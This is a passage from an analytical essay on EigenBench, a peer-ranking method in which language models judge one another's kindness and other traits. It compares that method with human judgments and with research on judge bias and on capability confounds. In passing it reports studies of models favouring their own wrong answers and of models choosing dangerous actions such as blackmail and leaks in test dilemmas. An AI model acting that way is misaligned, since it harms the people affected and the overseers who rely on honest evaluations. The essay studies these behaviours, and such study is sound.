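Chang and colleagues present ValueArena as the public front end for EigenBench. Visitors can also compare responses themselves to see which model shares their values. ValueArena includes GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every run and shifts the scores so that these three, instead of the whole group, average 1500. This makes separate runs on one trait easier to compare. Scores for different traits are harder to compare, because the three models may be typical in goodness but not in misalignment. The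 site advises treating such comparisons as rough.

The site warns that a bias shared by all judges will look like truth. This applies to the reference models too, since they don't provide an outside standard of kindness. The site also notes that loving and goodness tend to rise and fall together, so the two leaderboards may partly measure one general quality. *Side Effects of Character Training* found the opposite in a single model, where training that increased either trait reduced the other. The goodness criteria reward frankness and open disagreement with unethical views, while the loving criteria reward gentleness and reassurance. Both findings can be true, because a better model might manage more of both traits even if training a small one to be reassuring makes it less frank.

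ValueArena uses the same scenarios in every run on a constitution, so a model that those scenarios happen to suit has an advantage each time. The published margins of error don't account for this. However, the site also publishes its raw verdicts, so anyone can recalculate the margins by resampling whole scenarios and see which leaderboard positions still hold.

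## Comparison with human judges, who disagree

Chang and colleagues also checked the kindness ranking against people's judgments of the same eight models. They concluded that the models' verdicts agreed with people's about as closely as people agreed with each other. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because when people disagree, a judge can be close to all of them without judging well.

### Seven people and 3,000 verdicts

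The seven judges included some of the authors and outside volunteers. Each judge read two randomly chosen responses to each of about 50 scenarios from r/AskReddit and gave a verdict on each of the eight kindness criteria. Each person gave about 400 verdicts, for a total of around 3,000. Nobody judged conservatism or deep ecology.

Chang and colleagues then fitted a separate Bradley-Terry-Davidson model to the verdicts of each person and each language model. Each fit gives a trust vector, which divides a total of 1 among the eight candidates, like a row of the trust matrix. The distance between two judges is the sum of the absolute differences between their shares for each candidate. It ranges from 0 to 2, and half of it is the share of trust that one judge would have to move to match the other.

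The average distance was 0.3133 between two people and 0.3130 between a person and a model. Chang and colleagues take this to suggest that models approximate human judgments "about as closely as humans approximate each other".

The printed formula for the first figure averages over all 49 ways of pairing seven people with seven people. Seven of those pairs match a person with themselves, at a distance of zero. Leaving them out gives

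0.3133 × 49/42 = 0.366.

If the calculation followed the printed formula, the models were about 14% closer to people than people were to each other. This corrected figure looks even better for the models than the published one.

### A judge in the middle

Suppose four people divide their trust among four models. Each person gives 0.40 to a different favourite and 0.20 to each of the other three, so any two people are 0.40 apart. A judge that can't tell the models apart on kindness gives each of them 0.25, which is 0.30 from every person. By the test above, this judge approximates people better than they approximate each other.

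The same thing happens in larger groups. The distance between two people depends on how far each is from the average view, while the distance between a person and the average depends only on how far that person is from it. If people's views scatter evenly around the average, a judge exactly at the average is closer to them than they are to each other by a factor of about √2. Here that would mean a distance of about 0.26 instead of 0.366. The models are between the two, at 0.313.

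Small samples exaggerate the distances between people. With 50 scenarios and eight models, each person saw each model only about twelve times, so the fitted trust vectors contain a lot of chance error. The distance between two people includes both people's errors, while the distance between a person and a model includes one person's error plus the model's, which is presumably much smaller because models can give thousands of verdicts.

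By a rough calculation, two people with identical tastes who find all eight models equally kind and never declare ties would still have fitted vectors about 0.2 apart after 400 independent verdicts each. But the eight verdicts on one pair of responses are not independent. If they always agreed, each person would in effect have given only 50 verdicts, and the two vectors would be more than 0.5 apart. The corrected average of 0.366 is between these figures, so we can't tell how much the seven people really disagreed.

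The comparison needs a baseline, and the obvious one is a judge that trusts all eight models equally. Chang and colleagues don't report how far such a judge would be from the seven people, but their other results suggest that it would be quite close:

- Working backwards from the published Elo scores, the kindness leaderboard is only about 0.19 from equal trust. That is less than the average distance between a person and a model.
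- They also fitted one model to the verdicts of people and language models together, with a vector for each judge. The people's vectors pointed in very different directions, and their average was close to zero. A judge with a vector of zero gives every candidate the same strength.
- The people declared ties much more often than the models did, and frequent ties flatten a trust vector.

If equal trust were also about 0.31 from people, the human study would give no evidence that models recognise kindness. Checking this requires no new data. A stronger test would have several people judge the same pairs of responses, then compare how well a model, another person and a coin toss predict each person's choices.

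### Pairs on which people are split

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected data suited to this kind of test, though on general quality instead of kindness. They took 50 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, such as writing a motto for a social media page, and ten pairs of responses to each. For every pair, 25 people said which response they preferred. Language models also scored each response separately, and the team checked whether the difference between the two scores in a pair matched people's average preference.

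The table gives rank correlations for three kinds of score. The first is GPT-4o's rating of overall quality. The second comes from a reward model, which is trained to predict people's preferences. The third is based on how well a language model predicts the text of a response, not on a rating from the model.

| Source of the score | All 500 pairs | The 325 most disputed pairs | The 325 pairs rated most similar in quality |
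|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.239 | 0.032 | 0.204 |
| Reward model (Tulu 3 8B) | 0.404 | 0.169 | 0.223 |
| Predictability to Tulu 3 70B | 0.463 | 0.319 | 0.360 |

On the pairs that people disputed most, GPT-4o's ratings had essentially no relation to the average preference. Even an excellent judge would do worse on these pairs, because when 13 people prefer one response and 12 prefer the other, the average is close to zero and its direction is mostly luck. But the correlation for predictability on the same pairs was still 0.319, so the averages contained some signal that GPT-4o's ratings didn't capture.

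This version of GPT-4o is from November 2024, and newer judges may do better. An EigenBench judge also sees both responses together, which should make small differences easier to notice. But most of the possible comparisons here were between disputed pairs, and a ranking of models by kindness would depend on many pairs like them. A judge could match people well on the clear cases while its choices on the rest reflect little more than its own preferences.

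*Artificial Hivemind* is better known for a different claim, that models from different developers give very similar answers to open-ended requests. If models also judge alike, a panel of them would represent a narrower range of tastes than its size suggests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute the evidence that the answers are so similar. Jiang and colleagues had compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to be less similar. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, and 20% to 32% of those pairs passed the similarity threshold of 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. But without answers written by people for comparison, nobody knows whether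 models are unusually alike. The critique doesn't cover the original study's comparison with human ratings.

### When more than one verdict is defensible

Averaging people's verdicts can also hide what they think. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish forced-choice ratings, where the rater must pick one option, from response-set ratings, where the rater can mark every option they find reasonable.

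Suppose 100 people judge whether a blunt reply is kind. Forty would accept only "yes", 20 would accept only "no", and 40 find both answers reasonable. If those last 40 pick "yes" when they have to choose, 80% of the group will call the reply kind. If they pick "no", only 40% will, so the majority verdict changes even though the opinions are the same. A model whose answers reflect exactly the same opinions could therefore look wrong just because it picks differently when both answers seem reasonable.

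Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal all the answers a rater would accept unless the options cover every combination a rater might accept. For a yes/no question, adding "maybe" for people who accept both answers would be enough. In simulations, one rating per item with a complete set of options was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item with an incomplete set.

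They also compared five model judges on toxicity, using online comments that people had labelled "very toxic", "toxic", or "not toxic or hard to say". The last label combines two opinions, so the team tried different assumptions about how many of the people who chose it would also have accepted "toxic". If none of them would have, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with people on whether to allow or remove a comment 61% of the time, and Mistral Small 6% of the time. If 40% would have, the figures were 42% for Claude and 100% for Mistral. The labels don't show which assumption is right, so we can't tell from them which model is the better judge.

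The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, extends the experiments to 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges chosen by their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets.

EigenBench allows ties, which helps, but ties are ambiguous. A person might declare one because the two responses are equally kind, because either could reasonably count as kinder, or because neither has much to do with kindness. In the joint fit of people and models, the tie parameter λ ranged from 0.37 to 7.54, which means that judges would declare a tie between two equally strong responses between 16% and 79% of the time. People had the higher values, so they and the models may have had similar opinions about many pairs but recorded them differently. Letting judges mark every verdict they would accept would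 separate differences in opinion from differences in how readily they declare ties.

### Models that agree with each other

In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, a study of school tutoring, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) found that models were similarly reluctant to leave a case undecided. Two researchers separately labelled why a pupil had got a mathematics problem wrong in each of 100 cases. They chose from five causes, including uncertainty, a slip in the working and a gap in understanding, or a sixth label for cases where the transcript didn't contain enough information. They then settled their 29 disagreements by discussion. Three models from different developers labelled the same cases.

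| Comparison | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Two models with each other | 0.755 to 0.781 |
| One model with the final human labels | 0.524 to 0.597 |
| Majority vote of the models with the final human labels | 0.568 |
| The two researchers before their discussion | 0.588 |

The models agreed with each other much more than with the human labels, and a vote among them did no better than the best single model. The models tended to diagnose a gap in understanding, whatever the true cause was. In one case, the recording cut out before the pupil had finished a division, and the researchers decided that nobody could know what had gone wrong, but all three models diagnosed a gap in understanding. The models marked 9% to 10% of cases as lacking information, compared with 21% in the human labels. Using a stronger Gemini model at its highest reasoning setting didn't help (its kappa was 0.594).

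These models would pass by the standard of the EigenBench human study, because they agreed with the human labels about as well as the two researchers agreed with each other. But the models shared a systematic error that could lead a tutor to reteach something the pupil already understood. The researchers' agreement with the final labels was also much higher than 0.588. If they settled each disagreement by choosing one of their two original labels, the average researcher matched about 85 of the 100 final labels, or a kappa of about 0.8. That comparison favours the researchers, since they wrote the final labels themselves.

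The study is small and deliberately includes many difficult cases. Its question also has a factual answer in principle, even if a transcript doesn't reveal it. When models and people disagree about kindness, however, we can't assume that the models are wrong. In cultural consensus theory's terms, the models share a standard that differs somewhat from the people's.

Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, studied something closer to a value judgment, using a method much like EigenBench's. They had twelve openly available models compare pairs of debate arguments on logic, persuasiveness and how far the arguments helped to resolve the disagreement. They used a Bradley-Terry model to turn the verdicts into rankings, and compared these with rankings from almost 14,000 human comparisons. The best judge agreed with the human verdicts at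 a kappa of 0.493, and its rankings correlated with the human rankings at 0.33 to 0.48, depending on the measure.

These figures are far below the tau of 0.77 on GPQA, but ranking 1,271 single arguments is harder than ranking 15 models, whose scores average over hundreds of responses. Only one person judged each pair, so there is no way to know how well a second person would have done. When asked again, the models changed their verdicts in fewer than 8% of cases.

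### Two populations, one leaderboard

Even perfect data on people's preferences may not justify a single ranking. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues illustrate this in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* with two imaginary populations that choose among six models, a to f. In the first population, 60% rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order.

The second population has scattered tastes, with ten equal groups that each rank the models in their own order. Half the people rank model a first, 30% rank b first and 20% rank c first, and everyone ranks f fourth.

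In each of the fifteen pairs, 60% of people in both populations prefer the model that comes first alphabetically. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model uses only these totals, so it ranks the models a, b, c, d, e, f for both populations. This ranking works well for the scattered population, since anyone who tries the top three models will find their favourite. In the divided population, the top three are the models that 40% of people like least, and those people's favourite is ranked last.

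The vote totals are already exact, but they don't record which votes came from the same person, so collecting more votes of the same kind wouldn't help. If we knew that the people who prefer f to a also prefer f to b and c, we would see that a large group has no good option near the top.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a rule called local stability to prevent this. For every cutoff k, if a model is outside the top k, at most 1/k of users should prefer it to every model in the top k. In the divided population, 40% of people prefer f to all of the top three, which is over the limit of one third. The top five break the rule by a wider margin, since 40% still prefer f and the limit drops to one fifth. Moving f up to third place would fix both violations.

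They also give an algorithm that approximates this rule from a limited number of comparisons per user. Its theoretical guarantee is loose. It allows at least 16 times the limit, so it rules out nothing for a top ten. But in experiments built on LMArena data, the algorithm did better than its guarantee, while the usual Bradley-Terry ranking sometimes broke the rule.

The example applies directly to traits such as kindness. If 60% of users want reassurance from a kind assistant and 40% want candour, a leaderboard could be statistically sound and still give its top ranks to the models that the second group would find least kind.

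### What the judge vectors keep

EigenBench does better than an ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking here, because it records who gave each verdict and fits a separate set of strengths for every judge. To see the effect, suppose the members of the two populations were judges with equal weight and no ties, and that each judge's strengths halved from one rank to the next. The trust scores would then be:

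| Model | Divided population | Scattered population |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| b | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| c | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| d | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| e | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| f | 0.21 | 0.06 |

In the divided population, f moves from last place to second because EigenBench's trust depends heavily on first choices and a minority ranks f first.

The fitted vectors also show how varied the judges are. Two coordinates were almost enough for small groups, but in the run with 37 models, Chang and colleagues found that predictions of unseen verdicts improved up to about 30 coordinates and then levelled off. Models in a large group apparently differ in more than how strictly they apply one shared scale of kindness.

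The models may not have 30 different ideas of kindness, because a coordinate improves the predictions if it captures any stable preference, including one for a certain length or for a related model's style. The 37-model run also combined r/AskReddit questions with moral dilemmas, and a judge may value different things in each. To learn what the coordinates represent, researchers would have to read the responses that score high and low on each one.

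The final ranking keeps none of this detail because it reduces the 1,369 entries of the trust matrix to 37 scores, one per model. A middling score could mean that every judge was lukewarm or that half were enthusiastic and half disapproved. Publishing the rows of the matrix, or a separate ranking for each cluster of similar judges, would let readers tell these cases apart.

Weighting judges by their own scores also always shifts the result towards the majority. Suppose three models treat kindness as reassurance and two treat it as candour, and each judge gives models that share its view four times the strength of the others. The majority's share of the trust then rises slightly, from 62% with equal weights to 66% with EigenBench's weights.

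The judges are all language models, which is a more serious gap. If 40% of people hold a view of kindness that none of the models' judgments reflect, no row of the trust matrix will represent it, however many coordinates the fit has.

### Giving people part of the weight

Chang and colleagues offer a way to include people. A person judges responses as before but isn't a candidate, and the calculation gives that person's trust vector h a fixed share p of the weight:

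t = (1 − p) tT + p h

If there are several people, each gets their own share. Since people are not candidates, this part of the calculation doesn't depend on the premise that kinder models are better judges. It also resembles the weight that EigenTrust reserves for trusted computers.

In the three-model example from the section on how the rankings work, the final scores were 0.600, 0.236 and 0.164. Adding a person with 25% of the weight, who gives the models 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, changes the scores to 0.500, 0.215 and 0.285, so the third model overtakes the second. Part of the change is indirect, because the person also lowers the first model's score. This reduces the first model's influence as a judge, and it had favoured the second model.

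Chang and colleagues tried this on kindness with six models and two people, varying each person's weight from 0 to 100%. When neither person had any weight, the models' scores were generally between the two people's. We would expect this if the models were near the middle of human opinion, but a judge with no preferences would often score between the two people as well.

Someone has to decide which people to include and how much weight to give each. When people disagree, that choice can determine the ranking, and the calculation doesn't settle it. Either of two people who disagree could produce the leaderboard they prefer by taking most of the weight. Sampling error also matters, because a fixed weight doesn't shrink when a person has given few verdicts. With only about 50 scenarios per person, a model could gain or lose several places depending on which dozen of its responses that person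 happened to read.

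## Does having a trait make a model a better judge of it?

EigenBench gives more weight to judges with high scores, on the premise that a model with more of a trait is also better at judging it. This is almost certainly true on GPQA, where answering and judging are the same task, but being kind and judging kindness are separate tasks, so the premise needs its own evidence for kindness. Chang and colleagues aren't sure that it holds for every trait. It may even be backwards for excessive compliance, because a perceptive judge that isn't compliant could easily spot the fault, but its low score would give its judgments little weight.

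### What the weights can change

A simplified trust matrix shows when the weighting helps. Let x_j be candidate j's true kindness relative to the group average, g_i how sensitive judge i is to kindness, and e_ij that judge's error about the candidate. With N models, suppose that

T_ij = 1/N + g_i x_j + e_ij

If judge i has weight t_i, the final score of candidate j is

t_j = 1/N + G x_j + E_j

G is the weighted average of the judges' sensitivities, and E_j is the weighted average of their errors about candidate j. If the judges made no errors, any weights that make G positive would rank the candidates correctly. The weights therefore matter only because they change the size of G relative to the errors.

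Earned weights improve the ranking only if kinder models are more sensitive judges. In that case, these weights raise G and real differences stand out more. If kindness and sensitivity are unrelated, G is the same as with equal weights, but uneven weights cancel independent errors less well, so equal weights would be slightly better.

On the kindness leaderboard, the earned weights can't help or hurt very much, because they differ by at most a factor of two. The eight judges cancel one another's errors about as well as 7.6 equally weighted judges would. Compared with equal weights, the earned weights would raise G by 34% if only the most trusted judge could recognise kindness, and lower it by 31% if only the least trusted judge could. Whether having a trait makes a model a better judge of it matters more in a group like the one in the loving-Llama test, where two models had more than half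 the weight.

### Answering well and judging well

Most research on this question concerns general helpfulness. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) ranked 15 models twice, using GPT-4o as the standard both times. The first ranking was by how often GPT-4o preferred a model's responses to those of an older GPT-4 model, and the second was by how closely the model's verdicts on pairs of responses matched GPT-4o's. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.97 on Arena-Hard, a set of mostly technical requests, and 0.84 on AlpacaEval, whose requests are more open-ended.

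These figures exclude every pair for which GPT-4o's verdict changed with the order of the responses. Those pairs made up 51% of the Arena-Hard comparisons and 58% of the AlpacaEval ones. With all pairs included, the correlations drop to 0.79 and 0.74. Any kindness ranking will involve such close comparisons, because two decent replies often differ only slightly.

Because GPT-4o sets the standard for both rankings, this is also partly a test of whether a model shares GPT-4o's preferences. A model that prefers the same responses as GPT-4o will probably write similar ones too. When Liu and colleagues scored 23 models as judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came tenth with GPT-4o as the standard but first with a newer Claude model as the standard. If the best judge of helpfulness depends this much on which model sets the standard, the best judge of kindness probably does too.

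The link is also weaker among strong models. Across all 23 models, judging skill by GPT-4o's standard correlated at 0.86 with human votes on Chatbot Arena. Among the ten models people ranked highest, Kendall's tau, calculated from the published scores, is only about 0.2 by GPT-4o's standard and 0.4 by Claude's. Much of the overall correlation comes from the weaker models, which both write and judge badly.

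Earlier work had shown that a model's answers and judgments can conflict. For example, a model can reject its own answer to a mathematics problem. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' results, since one model can be better than another at both answering and judging and still contradict itself. Researchers also began to test judges directly, with benchmarks such as JudgeBench. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) mentions JudgeBench as a forerunner and separates a judge's consistency from its agreement with people. The two small judges it tested gave exactly the same verdict again 97% and 92% of the time.

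*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with answer keys. Eleven models each compared their own responses with those of seven others, and only pairs with exactly one correct response counted. Models that were more accurate at a task tended to be more accurate judges of it, with correlations of 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for factual questions and 0.90 for programming.

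Some of this correlation is built into the design, because one of the two responses always came from the judge. A judge could always pick its own response without reading either. If it solved 80% of problems, the other model solved 60% and their errors were independent, it would be right on 73% of the counted pairs. If it solved only 40%, it would be right on 31%. Judging accuracy would therefore rise with task accuracy even among judges with no skill at judging. A better test of the premise would have the models judge only other models' responses.

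### Judges that prefer their own answers

Chen and colleagues tested whether models are right to prefer their own responses. They call such a preference legitimate if only the model's own response is correct, and harmful if only the other one is. When Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own solution to a mathematics problem, it was right 97% of the time. But when its own solution was wrong and the other was right, it still preferred its own 86% of the time. Reasoning at length before giving a verdict made such errors less common.

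A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the solution, so a vote for its own wrong answer isn't necessarily favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge votes for the replacement just as often, authorship can't be the reason. Over 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Some models still had a clear bias. On mathematics, Qwen2.5 72B voted for its own wrong answers 20 percentage points more often than for other models' wrong answers, though this figure comes from only 20 questions.

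Both studies need to know which response was worse, and kindness has no answer key. Suppose a model writes candid replies and also prefers candid replies when it judges. It may be picking up on something about kindness that the other models miss, or it may just be favoring its own style. Its verdicts would look the same either way. It would also be both kind and a good judge of kindness by its own standard, so the premise that having a trait makes a model a better judge of it would seem to hold.

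On open-ended tasks, Roytburg and colleagues let a majority of three other models decide which response was better. They warn that these labels may have their own biases and are not a gold standard. Using such labels to check a peer ranking would also be circular, because both rely on agreement among models.

Self-preference may be a fairly small problem for EigenBench. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no self-preference on a task without an answer key when judges didn't know who had produced what. Labelling something as the judge's own work raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. EigenBench avoids this labelling bias by hiding the candidates' names. However, the judges in that study rated selections, which reveal less about their source than a page of prose does.

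A model might recognise its own prose when judging it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reports that the better a model recognises its own text, the more it favours that text. But when Roytburg and colleagues repeated those experiments on news summaries with their control, GPT-4 favoured its own inferior summaries less than other models' inferior ones.

If EigenBench samples uniformly, the judge is also one of the two candidates in 2/N of comparisons, which is a quarter of them in a group of eight. Recalculating the scores from its existing data without those verdicts would show how much they affect the scores. Excluding them wouldn't remove a judge's preference for other models that write in a similar style.

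### Behaving well and judging behaviour

The most direct evidence on the premise comes from safety tests. Wang, Han and colleagues ran several benchmarks on the same models in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026). In R-Judge, a model reads records of an AI agent's actions and decides whether each one is unsafe. In AgentHarm, the model is the agent, and it scores high on safety if it completes little of a harmful task. If the premise held for safety, models that behave more safely would also be better at spotting unsafe behaviour.

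Among the first seven models, those that were safer on AgentHarm tended to correctly pass a smaller share of harmless records as safe, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. That measure ignores how many unsafe records a judge misses, but averaging accuracy over safe and unsafe records gives much the same result, about −0.1 when calculated from the published table. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest agent of the 18 but barely better than chance as a judge, while DeepSeek V3 was the best judge but only the eighth-safest agent.

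This evidence is inconclusive even for safety, because a model can get a good AgentHarm score by being too weak to finish the task. That may be why such a small Llama came first. Still, the evidence doesn't suggest that safer models deserve more weight as judges of safety. Giving kinder models more weight in a kindness ranking would require a stronger relationship than this between having a trait and judging it well.

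Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to kindness in *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*. They built a game in which people and models write emails to solve awkward problems at work, and compared which emails ten model judges preferred. In one scenario, the writer has to refuse a new employee's request for a private office. Some emails reminded the employee that he now earns more than in his last job. Weaker judges tended to prefer these emails, but stronger judges disliked them, as did the researchers, who considered the reminder tactless.

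So on a leaderboard for tact, general ability would be a reason to trust a judge, whether or not its own emails were tactful. A weaker judge could even penalise a model for being more tactful. GPT-4o, one of the weaker judges, preferred emails in this scenario with tact ratings between 3.2 and 3.8 out of 7. Claude's emails averaged 4.3 and Gemini's 4.8, both above that range. A stronger Gemini model gave these ratings and was also one of the judges, but ratings by two other companies' models were similar.

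Nguyen and colleagues also found that stronger judges agreed with one another more. This complicates tracking a trait over time. If a leaderboard replaces its judges with newer models, the scores could change because the new judges rate the same behavior differently.

### Could a trait ranking just measure ability?

If general ability makes a model better at both writing and judging replies, a peer ranking could measure ability accurately and still reveal little about kindness. Ren, Basart and colleagues examined this problem for safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing* (2024). They gave each model one capability score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and common sense. The score is the weighted combination of results that best captures the differences between models, and it accounted for about 71% of the variance among chat models. They then correlated it with the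 models' safety scores, where higher always means safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, scored by a model | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Science questions | 0.78 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical conduct in text-based games | −0.50 |
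| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The 12 capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA track capability at least as well as a typical capability test does. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such general progress as progress on safety.

The results in this table tentatively suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge rise with capability, while scores on tests of propensity, or how a model tends to act, may not. This matters for EigenBench because its premise links the two. The candidates never see the constitution, so a kindness score mostly reflects propensity, but a judge has to know what counts as kind. If knowledge rises with capability and good conduct falls, as it does here, the best judges could be some of the worst-behaved models. The table covers only a few benchmarks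 and models from 2024 or earlier, so the pattern may not hold for kindness. But it is a reason to measure the relationship between being kind and judging kindness well before building that relationship into the weights.

Later studies found different relationships between ability and good conduct. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports that a model's general capability is only weakly related to its tendency to choose dangerous actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first for kindness in EigenBench, was among the models most prone to such actions, while Claude 4 Sonnet was much less prone to them. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, models' knowledge correlated positively with success at customer-service tasks (0.60) but negatively with safe conduct in fictional dilemmas, where the unsafe choices included blackmail and leaks (−0.44).

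In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models in 904 scenarios and found that models which did well on one kind of good behaviour, such as honesty, usually did well on others. They interpret this pattern as a general factor of alignment, but it could also come partly from the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, forming one overall impression of each response. The judge's scores correlated with people's at 0.84, but it agreed poorly with them about which specific faults a response contained.

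Five models appear in both this study and the EigenBench kindness ranking, though possibly in different versions. The two rankings put five of the ten pairs of models in the same order and five in the opposite order, so Kendall's tau is zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro is first of the five for kindness but fourth for alignment. These are different traits, so the rankings don't contradict each other, but a high kindness score shouldn't be taken as proof of good character in general.

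Length can affect a ranking too. On AlpacaEval, where a model compares responses to everyday requests, Gemini 2.0 Flash won 71.7% of its comparisons with the baseline and Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 32.0%, according to results that Liu and colleagues collected. After a correction for length, the figures were 53.9% and 46.5%, which narrowed the gap from about 40 points to about 7. The kindness scores have no such correction. One of the kindness criteria rewards considering everyone affected, and a longer reply has more room to do that. Some of the advantage of longer replies may therefore be deserved, but we can't tell how much without the correction.

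The published tables allow a direct comparison between trait scores and GPQA for five of the eight models in the trait rankings. Four were in the GPQA experiment, and Wang and colleagues list the developer's figure for the fifth, GPT 4.1.

| Model | GPQA score | Kindness | Conservatism | Deep ecology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 77.5% | 1538 | 1452 | 1526 |
| Kimi K2 | 75.8% | 1493 | 1439 | 1603 |
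| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 1435 | 1514 | 1472 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 68.4% | 1447 | 1516 | 1435 |
| GPT 4.1 | 66.3% | 1489 | 1505 | 1450 |

Among the first four models, kindness and deep ecology each reverse one of the six pairs in the GPQA order (tau = 0.67), and conservatism reverses five (tau = −0.67). Adding GPT 4.1 weakens the correlations to 0.4 for kindness, 0.6 for deep ecology and −0.4 for conservatism. A random order of five models would reach 0.4 or higher about 24% of the time, so these results may be due to chance. The correlation of −0.64 that disappeared in the tests by Wang and colleagues came from seven models, and we have only five.

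Even with more models, the negative figure for conservatism wouldn't show that the ranking is independent of capability. More capable models may write more qualified answers that judges find less conservative, so the score would fall as ability rises.

The planted-trait tests are more reassuring. The loving versions of Llama scored far above the original, though they were presumably about as capable, so the scores must reflect something besides ability. Ordinary models often differ more in ability than these versions do, so their scores could still depend mostly on ability.

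### Two missing experiments

The first experiment would compare earned weights with equal weights, both on GPQA and on a trait. On GPQA, a third version could give the least trusted judges the most weight. If all three rankings match the answer key about equally well, the agreement with GPQA doesn't support the premise.

Researchers can also compare equal and earned weights on kindness, but a difference between the resulting rankings wouldn't show which is right. A planted trait would help. Researchers could take pairs of replies from the loving Llama and the original, count how often each of a few dozen other models prefers the loving version, and check whether models with higher loving scores choose it more often. Neither version of Llama should be a judge, and some of the loving replies should be only slightly more loving than the originals, since almost any judge can recognise an obvious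 difference. This would directly test whether having a trait makes a model a better judge of it, at least for the kind of lovingness that the training produces.

The second experiment would hold capability constant, as Wang and colleagues did statistically. They ranked models on two measures and on knowledge, removed the part of each measure that knowledge could predict, and correlated what was left. AgentHarm and a separate test of resistance to harmful requests still correlated at 0.72, so the method can find a relationship that knowledge doesn't explain. For kindness, the two measures could be the peer score and the verdicts of a large group of people.

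Testing this would take many models. With 19 or 20, Wang and colleagues could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more. By a similar calculation, the 37 models in the largest EigenBench run would be enough to detect a correlation of about 0.45, and detecting one of 0.3 would take roughly 85 models. Models from the same developer tend to be alike, so the number needed is probably higher.

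Statistically correcting kindness scores for capability could also remove real differences in kindness. A more capable model may notice that a user is frightened when a weaker one doesn't, and reply more kindly as a result. To separate this from better writing, researchers could give small and large models from one family the same instructions to be kind, edit their replies to similar length and fluency, and have people judge how kind they are. If people still found the larger models' replies kinder, part of the link between capability and kindness would be real, and the correction would wrongly remove it.
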